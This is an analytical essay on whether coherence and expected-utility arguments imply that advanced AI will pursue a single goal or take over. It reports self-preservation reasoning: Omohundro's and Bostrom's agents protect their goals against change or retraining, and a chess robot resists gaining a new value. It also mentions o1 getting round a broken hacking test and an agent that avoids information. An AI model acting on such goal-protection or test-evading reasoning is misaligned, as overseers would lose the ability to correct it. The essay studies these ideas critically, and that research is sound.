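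Gustafsson's crucial premise is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. When the agent holds B and someone offers A, A+ is no longer available, so on his view it should not affect the decision, and taking A is not irrational. Yet the whole sequence from A+ to A is irrational, and he holds that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. The mistake must then have been giving up A+. From this he derives a general requirement to keep A+ whenever the alternative is to move on to a choice between B and A. He then uses it to construct a series of trades that forces an agent with preferential gaps to accept a loss.

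Thornley answers that Gustafsson is discussing what rational agents ought to do, while the argument about AI is a prediction of what machines will do. That prediction requires assuming that an advanced AI's choices won't depend on options it gave up earlier. A machine with a memory can easily violate this assumption, and doing so protects it from losses. Gustafsson replies that an agent holding B has no reason to care that A+ was once available, and that it could also protect itself by completing its preferences. Both points may be correct, but if there are two ways to avoid the loss, knowing that capable agents avoid it doesn't tell us which one they will use.

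Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives the mathematics of agents with incomplete preferences. It calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when it has a choice. Petersen's rule has the agent compare whole plans. At each point, the agent rules out any plan it likes less than another still open to it. It may follow any plan it has never ruled out.

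Comparing plans helps when a trade leads to something better. Suppose the agent starts with A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+. The researcher John Wentworth earlier suggested that agents with gaps in their preferences should trade only for something they strictly prefer. An agent following his advice would refuse B and miss A+. Petersen's agent gives up A because keeping it is worse than the plan ending in A+. It may then stop at B or continue to A+.

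Petersen proves that agents following his rule are invulnerable both when they know what will happen and when they face chance events. His results cover agents that make a new plan at each step, agents that predict their own later choices, and agents that stick to their first plan. For agents that replan, the proof under uncertainty also requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. He requires that preferences have no cycles containing a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity.

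Such an agent might slowly come to act as if its preferences were complete. Once it has given up A+ for B, it will refuse to swap B for A, as if it preferred B to A. Thornley accepts that this could happen after the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, but thinks it may take a very long time or never happen. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show it preferred hay all along. He proves that agents that meet options they had never thought of will always have some gaps in their preferences, however many choices they face.

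### The case for closing the gaps

Wentworth changed his mind about incomplete preferences. He and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with such preferences would do better by completing them. They picture the agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. These are their utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
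| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. So they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both would be happier with pepperoni.

John and David can agree in advance that John will sometimes allow a move from mushroom to anchovy and David will sometimes allow a move from anchovy to pepperoni. If they choose the two probabilities carefully, they get anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni raises each person's expected utility by 0.1. Once both vetoes are gone, the pair has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that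 an agent with gaps of this kind has an incentive to close them.

They acknowledge the argument's weak points. It assumes that John and David agree on how likely the offers are. It also assumes that they ignore the future when trading but consider it when making the agreement, which could make sense if a designer sets the preferences beforehand. More importantly for the dispute with Petersen, their agent accepts only trades it strictly prefers, so it misses the route through anchovy. Petersen's agent can go through B to reach A+ without first ranking A against B.

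A critic of Petersen's proofs objects that Petersen's agent completes its preferences at the start, when it chooses a plan. The objection has some force, because the agent's behaviour after that choice may be indistinguishable from that of an expected utility maximiser. Thornley seems to be right that avoiding losses doesn't require complete preferences, but the weaker claim that a capable agent will often look as if it had them is easier to defend.

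Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design agents that willingly let people shut them down. But gaps alone don't make an agent safe. In the committee picture, if the members disagree about eggs and albums but all want more electricity, the agent will prefer more electricity.

### A utility function for a robot that only twitches

In 2018 Shah argued that even if an advanced AI satisfied every axiom, we could infer almost nothing from this about its behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

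Take a robot with a fixed program that makes it twitch. Let a history $h$ be a complete record of what happens to the robot and what it does. Define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one the program produces} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If no chance is involved, a utility function can give 1 to the single history that the robot produces and 0 to every other. For example, suppose the robot twitches its left or right arm once a second for three seconds. If its program produces left, left, right, that sequence gets 1 and the other seven possible sequences get 0. The robot's expected utility is 1, the highest possible, so it is a perfect expected utility maximiser under this function.

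Shah's robot is not trying to twitch, however. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might guard its plug and stockpile batteries. Shah's robot stops if someone unplugs it, and the history in which it stops is the one with utility 1. A money pump can't exploit it either, because if its program makes it pay three cents to get back what it started with, that payment is part of the history it ranks highest.

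The same defence sometimes applies to people. Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The passenger isn't worried, because they wanted to visit Paris and come back. We can call a circular series of trades a loss only if we know that the agent didn't value anything along the way.

Shah also considers a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything exactly. Anyone who fears superintelligence in our world should presumably fear it there too. But such a world has no gambles, so the independence and continuity axioms don't apply, and the theorem amounts to little more than the claim that the AI ranks outcomes without cycles. It would be odd if that were enough to show that the AI will try to take over.

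Contrary to a common worry, a slightly wrong utility function need not lead a powerful AI to disaster. Shah points out that if $U$ wrongly gives 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, the result is a sore toe. The frightening cases involve errors about something broad, such as whether people care about their experiences being real. Those are errors in a goal, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent has a goal.

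### Restricting what utility can depend on

Shah's construction works because a history can include the agent's own actions. The result changes if utility can depend only on the final state of the world. The agent with circular preferences could have finished with C and all its money, but it finished with C and three cents less. If it prefers more money to less when everything else is equal, no utility function over final states can make those trades the best choice.

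Restricting preferences to states of the world still allows some idle agents. A robot that is indifferent between all final states has a constant utility function, so anything it does, including twitching, maximises that function. The restriction also excludes ordinary preferences, such as a chess player's wish to win without cheating, which depends on how the game was played as well as the final position. Shah therefore sees no reason to assume in advance that an AI's preferences will be only about states of the world.

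Yudkowsky has replied that this misses the original point. He argues that if training scores an AI on later outcomes, strategies that keep returning it to where it started will score badly, and training will remove any preference for them. He explains in the same way why animals mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. This may well be true, but it adds a premise about training that the theorem lacks. In the same discussion, a critic divided the argument into a claim that an AI will care about outcomes and a claim about what a very competent agent does if it cares about them. Coherence arguments support only the second claim.

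The critic illustrates the missing premise with a school class playing a pretend stock market. The pupils want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers and don't care about finishing with a lot of pretend money, so they pass up obvious profits. By their own standards, they have lost nothing. Another participant replied that such pupils would quickly run out of pretend money, and that anyone trading for profit would then set the prices. This fairly describes how a market can select for consistency, but it requires at least one trader who wants the money.

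One could also require the utility function to be simple. The twitching robot's function looks short only because it refers to whatever the program does. Without that reference, it would have to list the right twitch for every situation. Ronny Fernandez develops this idea in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He agrees with Shah that fitting some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. But he thinks a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected utility maximiser.

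Fernandez has two standards for "best". The first is that the prediction takes less work. For example, it is easier to guess a chess program's next move by asking what would help it win than by working through its code by hand. The second is that a shorter computer program can make the prediction. A program that predicts the robot only has to print "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and searched for the action with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate.

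Shah replies that the definition is too broad to support an argument for AI risk. Many people with no technical training, including some of his relatives, predict their laptops best by treating them as if they had goals, but that is no reason for them to worry that the laptops will take over the world. He adds that Fernandez's view is compatible with his own aim, which was to get people to base their arguments on goal-directedness rather than utility maximisation.

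The laptop example is a good objection to a standard that depends on how much the observer knows. It is weaker against the shortest-program standard, which doesn't change when a relative learns how laptops work. Still, a mouse may well count as goal-directed by that standard without being a threat to civilisation. A simple goal isn't necessarily dangerous either. "Always choose the option labelled A" is a very simple rule, and a utility function that rewards following it gives the agent no reason to collect resources.

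### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that a consistent agent could in principle do anything, including twitch. But she objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, whereas people worried about AI want to know what is likely. Consistency can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out.

She also objects that being able to fit a utility function to an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent is internally consistent. She compares two parked cars, each containing a couple. In one, the couple is enjoying the view. In the other, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look identical for now, but the second couple has a reason to settle their disagreement and drive off.

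The gym assistant can be in the same position as the quarrelling couple. If it wants that exact series of purchases, nothing is wrong. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and it weighs these differently each time it compares two offers, then its preference for saving money gives it a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and a rival assistant that doesn't waste money has an advantage.

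Grace expects such repairs to leave an agent close to where it began. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will, after some reflection, more plausibly settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. Settling on one exchange rate also makes the agent less wasteful. Similarly, a company that appoints a new chief executive every week, each with different plans, achieves less than it would under any one of them. Grace therefore guesses that agents usually become more goal-directed, in Shah's intuitive sense, as they become more consistent.

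This answers a common overstatement of Shah's case. His construction doesn't show that an agent with real preferences has no reason to make them consistent. But Grace has to start with an agent that already has something like preferences, and she says the arguments don't obviously apply to one that merely tends to behave in certain ways. The pressure towards consistency also hasn't stopped humans from giving inconsistent answers to Allais's puzzle, even after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and repairing preferences has downsides of its own.

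Another of her examples shows a limit on what the pressure can do. Suppose an agent values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. Its preferences are unusual but consistent, so it has no internal reason to change them. Its owner might want to change them, though, after refusing to pay $13 for a red ball and then finding that the agent has bought one for $15 because it was Tuesday. That correction would bring the agent closer to what its owner wants, which is not the kind of consistency that people fear.

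### From caring about outcomes to being consistent

Despite these objections, an agent that cares about outcomes should still tend towards consistency. If it wants certain results and can use money, time or energy to get them, it has a reason to stop spending those resources on choices that lead it back to where it started. It may keep some gaps in its preferences and tolerate inconsistencies that waste little. But the more it cares about results and the better it is at noticing waste, the more useful expected utility should be for describing it. Shah does not dispute this, and says that the theorem describes how a goal-directed agent should think.

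Consistent preferences don't imply a single dangerous goal. One utility function can cover several goals, as with the parent who balances children, work, sleep and music. A household robot's utility might go up by 10 if dinner is ready and by 5 if the floors are clean, and down by 1,000 if it hurts or deceives anyone. This robot can satisfy all four axioms as well as a paperclip maximiser does. If it really maximised its utility, Bostrom's worry about endless checking would apply to it too, and it might go to strange lengths to be sure that dinner was ready. But whether it would harm people in the process depends on the numbers in its utility function, which the axioms don't specify. Fitting utility functions to language models' answers has the same limitation, since a good fit is evidence of consistent preferences whatever those preferences are.

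The theorem also does not imply that preferences last, because it concerns the choices an agent would make at a given time. Someone who prefers tea to coffee on Monday and coffee to tea on Tuesday can satisfy the axioms on both days. A trader might profit from the change, but each exchange would be good according to the person's preferences that day. Petersen's formal framework likewise assumes that preferences are stable.

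The theorem doesn't show that a superintelligence would take over the world without separate reasons to think that it will care about outcomes, that the same concern will persist across its tasks, and that what it wants would make a takeover worthwhile. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that people will build goal-directed AI, but that none of them comes from the coherence theorems.

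## How training and self-correction could produce a single goal

Consistency theorems don't give an AI a goal, so a lasting goal would have to come from somewhere else. Developers might instil one by training models on longer and longer tasks. An AI that could rewrite itself might make its own aims more consistent, and competition might drive out AIs that undermine their own efforts. These processes probably push towards some form of coherence, but it is harder to show that they would produce one goal that governs everything a system does.

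### Training on longer tasks

AI companies want agents that can work for hours or days without help, using software tools, browsing websites and writing code. One job may take hundreds of steps. According to *Environments as Scaffold* (2026), developers usually give a language model some supervised training and then switch to reinforcement learning.

The score often depends only on the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. In a simplified model of this kind of training, *h1* (2025) assumes that an agent earns a reward of 1 if it gets every step right and 0 otherwise. If $p_j$ is the probability that it gets step $j$ right after getting all the earlier steps right, its chance of earning the reward on a task of $h$ steps is

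$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_h .$$

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes a ten-step task 90 percent of the time, but a hundred-step task only 37 percent of the time. To finish the longer task 90 percent of the time, it has to get each step right 99.9 percent of the time. In this model, training on short tasks makes an agent more reliable at each basic step, which also helps it late in a long task. But staying accurate that late takes an additional skill, which the agent can improve only by training on tasks that last at least that long. Training only on short tasks therefore isn't enough for developers who want an agent to work all day.

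Real tasks usually allow an agent to correct mistakes, so training also rewards checking work, keeping notes and trying another approach when the first one fails. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that reliably solve extremely difficult problems over long periods. As long as that continues, we should expect AI systems to plan and persist more.

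But this training rewards an agent for finishing whatever task it is given. *h1* represents the task mathematically as an input, and training adjusts the agent's skills. An agent can use the same skills to prepare a tax return and then edit a film script. If it kept working on the tax return after receiving the script, it would score zero on the script. Training on varied tasks therefore penalises the crudest kind of single-mindedness.

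For one goal to cover all these tasks, the agent would have to want something they have in common. It might want high scores, and treat tax returns and film scripts as ways of getting them. It might come to value things that help with most tasks, such as computing time, for their own sake, much as the chest-opening agent came to value keys. Or it might have an unrelated goal and do its assigned work well to keep further training from changing that goal. As long as these agents behave like one that simply does what people ask, they earn the same rewards, and training on outcomes can't separate them.

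Whether training rewards a goal that spans many jobs also depends on whether those jobs are scored together. Suppose an agent could spend an hour of today's job on something that would help with tomorrow's. If developers score the two jobs separately, as in ordinary training, the agent loses points today, and training doesn't credit that hour with tomorrow's gain. Ordinary training therefore doesn't directly reward a goal that spans jobs, though it doesn't penalise one either unless pursuing it lowers the score on a job. This could change if developers trained agents on assignments such as running a business for a year. The hundreds of jobs in that year would count towards one score, and an agent that kept the year's result in view would do better.

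In very long tasks, however, it is hard to work out how much each action contributed to the outcome. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify this as a major bottleneck in *From Outcomes to Actions*. If a job of 300 steps succeeds, a simple training method makes all 300 actions more likely, including the useless ones. An agent that happened to rename its files before a few successes might start doing so every time. These accidents tend to cancel out over enough attempts, but each attempt at a long task uses a lot of computing time. Jiang and colleagues try to reduce the noise by grouping actions and situations with similar meanings. If methods like theirs succeed, training on long tasks will shape behaviour more precisely. Until then, it may give an agent odd habits as well as skill at finishing jobs.

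### Learning to anticipate one's own choices

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) proves that reinforcement learning can make an agent more coherent in one precise sense. The agent starts with a model that predicts the usual pattern of actions. To pursue a goal, it estimates which action is likely now, given that the attempt succeeds. But this estimate assumes that its later actions will follow the usual pattern, when in fact the agent will be aiming for success then too.

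In their example, a runner in a mountain race can take a fast path over a ridge or a slow path through a forest. Both paths later fork. On the ridge, one branch leads to the finish and the other into a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead to the finish, but they are so slow that the runner succeeds only three-quarters of the time. The predictive model assumes that runners choose at random at every fork, so it gives the ridge a 1/2 chance of success and the forest 3/4. An agent that chooses in proportion to these chances takes the ridge only 40 percent of the time. Yet if it did take the ridge, it would succeed every time, because no successful runner goes into the chasm and so it would always choose the safe branch.

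Retraining the agent on its own successful attempts gradually corrects this, so its early choices come to reflect what it will do later. In the calculation, the agent's chance of choosing the ridge rises to 47 percent after the second round, 54 percent after the third, and about 90 percent after the tenth.

Karwowski and Douglas measure incoherence as

$$\kappa(\pi) = \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{Q}\right),$$

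where $\pi$ is the agent's actual pattern of behaviour and $\pi^{Q}$ is the pattern it would follow if each choice took proper account of its own later choices. KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it is zero when they are the same. They prove that retraining an agent on its own actions lowers its incoherence and increases its reward.

This is probably the clearest support for the idea that training produces coherence, but the proof concerns one environment with one reward fixed in advance. It shows how an agent comes to pursue that reward more consistently. An agent trained separately on a thousand races could become coherent in each one without acquiring an aim that carries over from one race to the next. Karwowski and Douglas also leave open how their account relates to the reinforcement learning methods that developers use on language models.

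They also describe the same process mathematically in another way, with the reward at the end spreading back to earlier steps. In the mountain race, choosing the safe branch would then earn its own reward. If something similar happens inside a trained agent, the agent may come to care about useful steps as well as the result, so long training could leave it with more goals than it started with.

### An AI that rewrites itself

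The best-known argument that an AI would make itself more coherent is in *The Basic AI Drives*, by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008). By a "drive" he means a tendency that an AI will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have drives to improve themselves and to turn their goals into a utility function.

He set out the reasoning in a conference talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). It starts with a system trying to achieve some goal. If the system can change its own software, a faster algorithm or a better way of learning will help it with everything it does afterwards. But a change that accidentally altered its goals could make it work against its present ones from then on. So it has reason to study itself carefully and make its goals explicit before changing anything.

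Making goals explicit exposes conflicts between them. A robot that cares about playing both chess and checkers has to decide how much of one game is worth how much of the other. Omohundro expects it to settle this with a utility function, because an agent with circular preferences can waste its resources. A self-improving AI could search its own design for such faults, including ones no rival has discovered, and would have an incentive to remove them all if doing so didn't take too many resources.

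The AI would then protect the resulting goal. Omohundro describes an agent that loves books until a mutation or a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. While it still loves books, it has a strong reason to prevent that change. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

This protection has exceptions. An agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and show this desire to others so that they leave it alone. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* also describes stranger cases, in which a system bargains over its goals. A very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system might agree to changes that kept some of its original goals if the alternative was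 destruction. Omohundro considers such cases rare, though they would matter more in a world where many AIs bargained with one another.

Bostrom makes the same prediction with his principle of goal-content integrity, which he thinks may be more fundamental than survival for an AI. A program can copy itself or move to another machine, so it needn't care whether this copy survives as long as something with its goals does. He limits the principle to final goals. An agent trying to cure a disease will still drop the goal of testing a particular drug once it learns that the drug doesn't work.

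The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects that this explains why an AI would keep a fixed goal, but not how it would come to have one. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments both start with a system that already has goals. If training produces something less definite, such as a habit of doing what each user asks, neither argument shows that the habit will turn into a lasting goal.

A system can only want to protect a goal from future changes if the goal concerns the future. An agent whose only goal is to fix a bug this afternoon gains nothing by making sure it will still want to fix it next month.

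Protecting a utility function doesn't reduce it to one goal either. A robot that values both chess and checkers has a reason to make sure it keeps valuing both. The argument therefore supports fixed goals much better than it supports a single goal.

It also isn't clear that an AI can both repair its preferences and protect them. Bales considers an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing a successor without these circular preferences. The successor has to lack at least one of the three. If it prefers A to C instead, it may pay money to swap C for A. But the original AI prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying to make things worse. An AI that was losing a lot of money to its circular preferences would probably accept this, but one that rarely encountered A, B and C might reasonably keep them.

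### Competition

Rivals can exploit an agent's faults even if the agent has no wish to fix them. Omohundro notes that an adversary has an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and use them to take its money. Competition between developers could also penalise such faults. Bales describes a process in which people work to make AI more capable, keep the most capable systems and abandon the rest, and increasingly use AI to help them. If inconsistent preferences make a system less competent, this process should tend to make preferences more consistent.

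Competition leaves a lot of inconsistency in place, however. Omohundro himself says that it only acts on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote. Suppose its three members rank the options like this:

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

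A board that decides by majority vote can have inconsistent preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. For example, Alice and Bob could outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol could outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice could outvote Bob to choose Z over X. Companies face intense competition, yet many of their boards decide this way. Democracies face rivals too, and their governments' preferences can change at every election. Bales infers that such inconsistencies must do little harm, or that the procedures have benefits that make up for it.

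This is reasonable evidence about competition between humans but weaker evidence about competition between AIs, because companies mostly compete with other companies whose boards have the same fault. A superhuman trader might profit from circular preferences that no human rival would notice.

Bales also suggests that intelligence may make consistency harder. Many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, possibly because an intelligent agent notices finer differences between situations, forms preferences about them, and so has more preferences to keep consistent. He doesn't consider this decisive.

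Even where competition removes waste, it doesn't necessarily favour AIs with goals of their own. Customers pay developers for finished work, so a developer would lose business if customers noticed its model neglecting that work to pursue some other aim. Competition between developers therefore seems mostly to strengthen the incentive to train agents on long tasks. It would be different if AIs owned property and kept their profits. Those that reinvested everything would gradually come to control more than those that spent their profits, and the most powerful AIs might then be the ones that cared most about growth.

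Competition might also change an AI's goals rather than keep them stable. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI could benefit from altering its utility function so that others would believe its promises and threats. Other agents would need to observe at least part of that function, which is a demanding condition when even developers can't read a model's goals directly. If that condition were met, Miller and colleagues think that AIs in very competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing other agents. An AI that at first cared only about paperclips could end up caring about something quite different because that made it a better negotiator.

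### When a repair is worth making

An agent that can remove every inconsistency in its preferences still has to decide which ones are worth the trouble. Bales argues that the benefits of removing them all are smaller than they look, because an inconsistency only harms the agent if it matters in practice. For example, someone who wants to exploit an AI's circular preferences about a rare mineral needs to know about them and own some of the mineral. Perfect consistency also wouldn't protect the AI from fraud, threats or a trader who knows more about the stock market, so someone determined to take its money could use one of those methods instead.

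The drawbacks of making an AI's preferences consistent are easier to overlook. Developers could instead use that effort to teach the AI about finance, which might protect it better. Calculating expected utilities also becomes impractical when an agent distinguishes between very many possible states of the world. The agent can group similar states, but then it ignores differences that may matter. Bales concludes that AI will probably not satisfy all the axioms, but that development could still push it towards behaving like an expected utility maximiser, especially in common situations and where others are likely to exploit its mistakes.

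Some invented numbers show how an agent might make the decision. Suppose it has $T$ hours of work ahead, a conflict between its preferences wastes a share $s$ of what it does, and finding and repairing the conflict takes $c$ hours. The repair saves $s(T-c)$ hours of work, so it is worthwhile when

$$s(T-c) > c.$$

| Share of work wasted | Hours of work ahead | Hours to repair | Hours saved | Worth repairing? |
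|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1,000 | 10 | 49.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 percent | 1,000 | 10 | 4.95 | No |
| 0.5 percent | 1,000 | 2 | 4.99 | Yes |
| 0.5 percent | 10,000 | 10 | 49.95 | Yes |

The agent should repair the large conflict but leave the small one alone. Repairing the small conflict would also be worthwhile if it took only two hours, or if the agent had ten times as much work ahead. More capable agents may well repair themselves faster and work for longer, and a thousand copies of an agent could all use a repair that one of them had made. Greater capability could therefore lead to more thorough repairs. But it also brings new skills and interests, which can create new conflicts, so an agent that keeps learning may always have some small inconsistencies that aren't worth fixing.

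Bostrom accepts this kind of reasoning about mental improvement in general. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. But he also describes a case in which improvement would be extremely valuable. If an agent's goals had almost no upper limit and it could become the first superintelligence, it might gain the power to shape the whole future. For such an agent, $T$ is enormous, and fixing even a tiny conflict would justify years of work. The effort of making repairs is therefore least reassuring in the situation people fear most, though only if the agent already has goals that extend that far.

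### Rewarding more than outcomes

The pressure to maximise expected value also depends on what developers reward. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems to obey absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. The agent first compares its options by how seriously they risk violating its duties, and considers their other expected benefits only if they tie. If it refused to take any risk, it couldn't drive to the supermarket, because it might hit someone. Barrington therefore rounds the expected violation, so that a very small one counts as zero.

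This agent isn't an expected value maximiser. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, and he knows that exactly one chamber is loaded. If that chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. Otherwise, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and not pulling it will do no harm.

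Suppose Ronnie's rule allows him to take a 1 percent risk of killing one person. If enough other lives are at stake, he should pull the trigger. But if he knew the loaded chamber was in position, he would refuse, because pulling the trigger would certainly kill Amber. If he knew it wasn't, he would also refuse, because he would be frightening her for nothing. He would refuse whichever fact he learned, yet he pulls the trigger when he doesn't know. A maximiser whose utility depends only on what happens to Amber and the others would never do this.

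Coherence arguments might suggest that a capable AI would learn to abandon such a rule. Barrington replies that this assumes training rewards only the value of outcomes, and he describes two ways to train an agent differently. Developers could make the reward depend on the risks the agent takes. If a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50 percent chance of killing the patient, they would punish the agent for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. More training would then strengthen the agent's refusal. Alternatively, they could train one part of the system to find valuable plans and another to veto those that carry unacceptable risks. The planning part would learn that it gains nothing by proposing plans the other will veto.

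Barrington is right that becoming more capable doesn't by itself force an AI to care only about outcomes, but his proposals may be hard to carry out. A computer can easily check whether a program passes its tests, but judging every risk that an agent took while writing it requires much closer supervision. Developers in a hurry have a reason to choose the easier check. Barrington also expects an AI to look for loopholes in its duties, so developers have to specify those duties precisely. In the system with a veto, the planning part could still be a single-minded optimiser. As it became more capable, it might find more harmful plans that the part with the veto failed to recognise.

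Ronnie's rule also gives him a reason not to look inside the revolver, because if he found the loaded chamber in position, he would have to let many people die. An AI with a similar rule might avoid information that could prevent it from doing what it considers valuable.

### Values that change as people pursue them

Humans, the most capable agents we have long experience of, often let their values change. Bostrom gives the example of someone who may not care much about children now but decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. Someone determined to protect their present goals might see that change as a reason not to become a parent.

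Bostrom suggests that such a person may already have a deeper goal, like becoming someone who loves another person for their own sake. The change would then serve a goal that stays the same. This may be true of many parents. But we can invent a deeper goal to explain almost any change in what someone wants, and it helps us predict what they will do only if we can identify it beforehand.

Other values change because people learn more about what they were trying to do. Suppose a manager wants to treat her staff fairly, so she gives everyone the same hours. After a year of hearing about sick parents and school holidays, she decides that equal hours aren't fair. We could say that her goal has changed, or that she now understands the same goal better. An AI trained to be helpful could be in the same position. It can't simply protect its goal from change if it is still working out what being helpful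 means.

People's projects also don't have to serve one larger purpose. A commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* observes that people tend to get better at whatever they do, but can take up completely new projects that don't fit with their earlier ones. The commenter is open to the idea that sufficiently capable minds would eventually organise everything around one grand project, but hasn't seen a good argument for it.

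People may let their values drift partly because they can't edit their own brains to prevent it. An AI that could edit itself might be able to keep its goals from changing. It would have a strong reason to do so if it already cared about the distant future and knew exactly what it wanted. But if it was still learning what it valued, locking in its present goals could prevent it from correcting a mistake.

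## The hypothesis that smarter agents are less coherent

People let their values change, and they also fail at the goals they have. Someone saving for a house spends the deposit on a car, and someone who needs more sleep stays up late reading. In a 2023 blog post, Sohl-Dickstein proposed that such behaviour is typical of intelligent agents, and that they tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He called this the "hot mess theory of intelligence". If he is right, improving an AI would usually make it less like a single-minded optimiser.

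### Why intelligence might bring disorder

He starts with humans, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet but pursue inconsistent goals and constantly sabotage themselves. He also doubts that smarter people are more consistent than others. These are fair reasons not to assume that intelligence brings coherence, but humans look incoherent partly because they have more ways to fail. Someone who makes ten resolutions and keeps three has broken seven, but he has still organised more of his life around a plan than a dog, which can't make resolutions at all.

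Sohl-Dickstein had also noticed that when the language models of the time did something unexpected, it was ill-conceived, and they were almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of their instructions. Their behaviour could depend on small changes in the wording of the request or on the random numbers the software drew. This is good evidence about those models, but weaker evidence about later ones trained to finish long tasks. When o1 found a way round its broken hacking test in 2024, its behaviour was unexpected but served the goal the testers had set.

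His most general reason is that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Acting only to maximise one utility function is an extremely strong constraint, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. Counting the possible conflicts between an agent's habits makes this plausible. If any two habits can conflict, an agent with 10 habits has 45 possible conflicts and an agent with 100 has 4,950. But an agent that keeps learning may also get better at noticing and settling conflicts, and we can't tell from the number of pairs whether it will keep up with them.

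Training doesn't automatically impose a single objective either. People use language models for jobs that have little to do with predicting text, the objective of the first stage of training. Sohl-Dickstein argues that even reinforcement learning, which looks more like the pursuit of a fixed objective, usually isn't. Systems trained this way often have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how well things are going. Each adjusts to the other, so the actor's target keeps changing. The system also usually learns partly from out-of-date records of its own behaviour. Karwowski and Douglas's proof that reinforcement learning makes an agent more coherent assumes a fixed reward, so it may not cover this messier process. Still, programs trained with an actor and a critic have become very good at winning video games, so training with a changing target can produce an agent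 that pursues a goal well.

### The 2023 survey

Since "intelligent" and "coherent" have no agreed objective measures, Sohl-Dickstein tested his hypothesis by asking people for their opinions. He thought this was fair because the usual argument for disaster relies on the same vague concepts. He recruited 14 people he knew, who all had a doctorate or were working towards one. Most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. He describes the survey as a pilot and its results as suggestive.

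Four of these people each listed a different kind of entity: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies, governments and charities. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Hägele and colleagues, who describe the survey again in their 2026 paper, give the number of participants as 15, probably because they added the four list writers to the 11 raters, although one person did both.

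The people ranking intelligence had to judge what each entity was capable of, ignoring how effectively it used its abilities. Those ranking coherence received one question phrased three ways: how well they could explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to maximise a single fixed utility function, how closely its behaviour matched a consistent set of goals, and how far it was from being a "hot mess" that undermines itself. They had to judge machine learning models by their behaviour in use, not during training.

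Sohl-Dickstein sensibly didn't tell the raters his hypothesis, shuffled the entries for each of them, and asked each rater about only one of the two properties. But the person listing humans didn't want to name anyone as unusually stupid, so that list ran only from average to high intelligence. It also included fictional characters, whom Sohl-Dickstein analysed separately, as he had said in advance he would. Their rankings made little sense because some raters placed them among real people and others put them at the bottom for intelligence.

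He then averaged each entity's ranks. Among living creatures, including humans, the second group tended to consider those that the first group ranked as smarter less coherent. The same was true among organisations and among machine learning models.

The relationship between intelligence and coherence differed among the three categories, however. Raters considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures they judged equally intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain the difference, because extra intelligence persists only if animals use it to survive and reproduce. He adds that evolution doesn't reliably optimise anything. For example, a peacock's tail can help a male compete for mates while leaving the species worse off.

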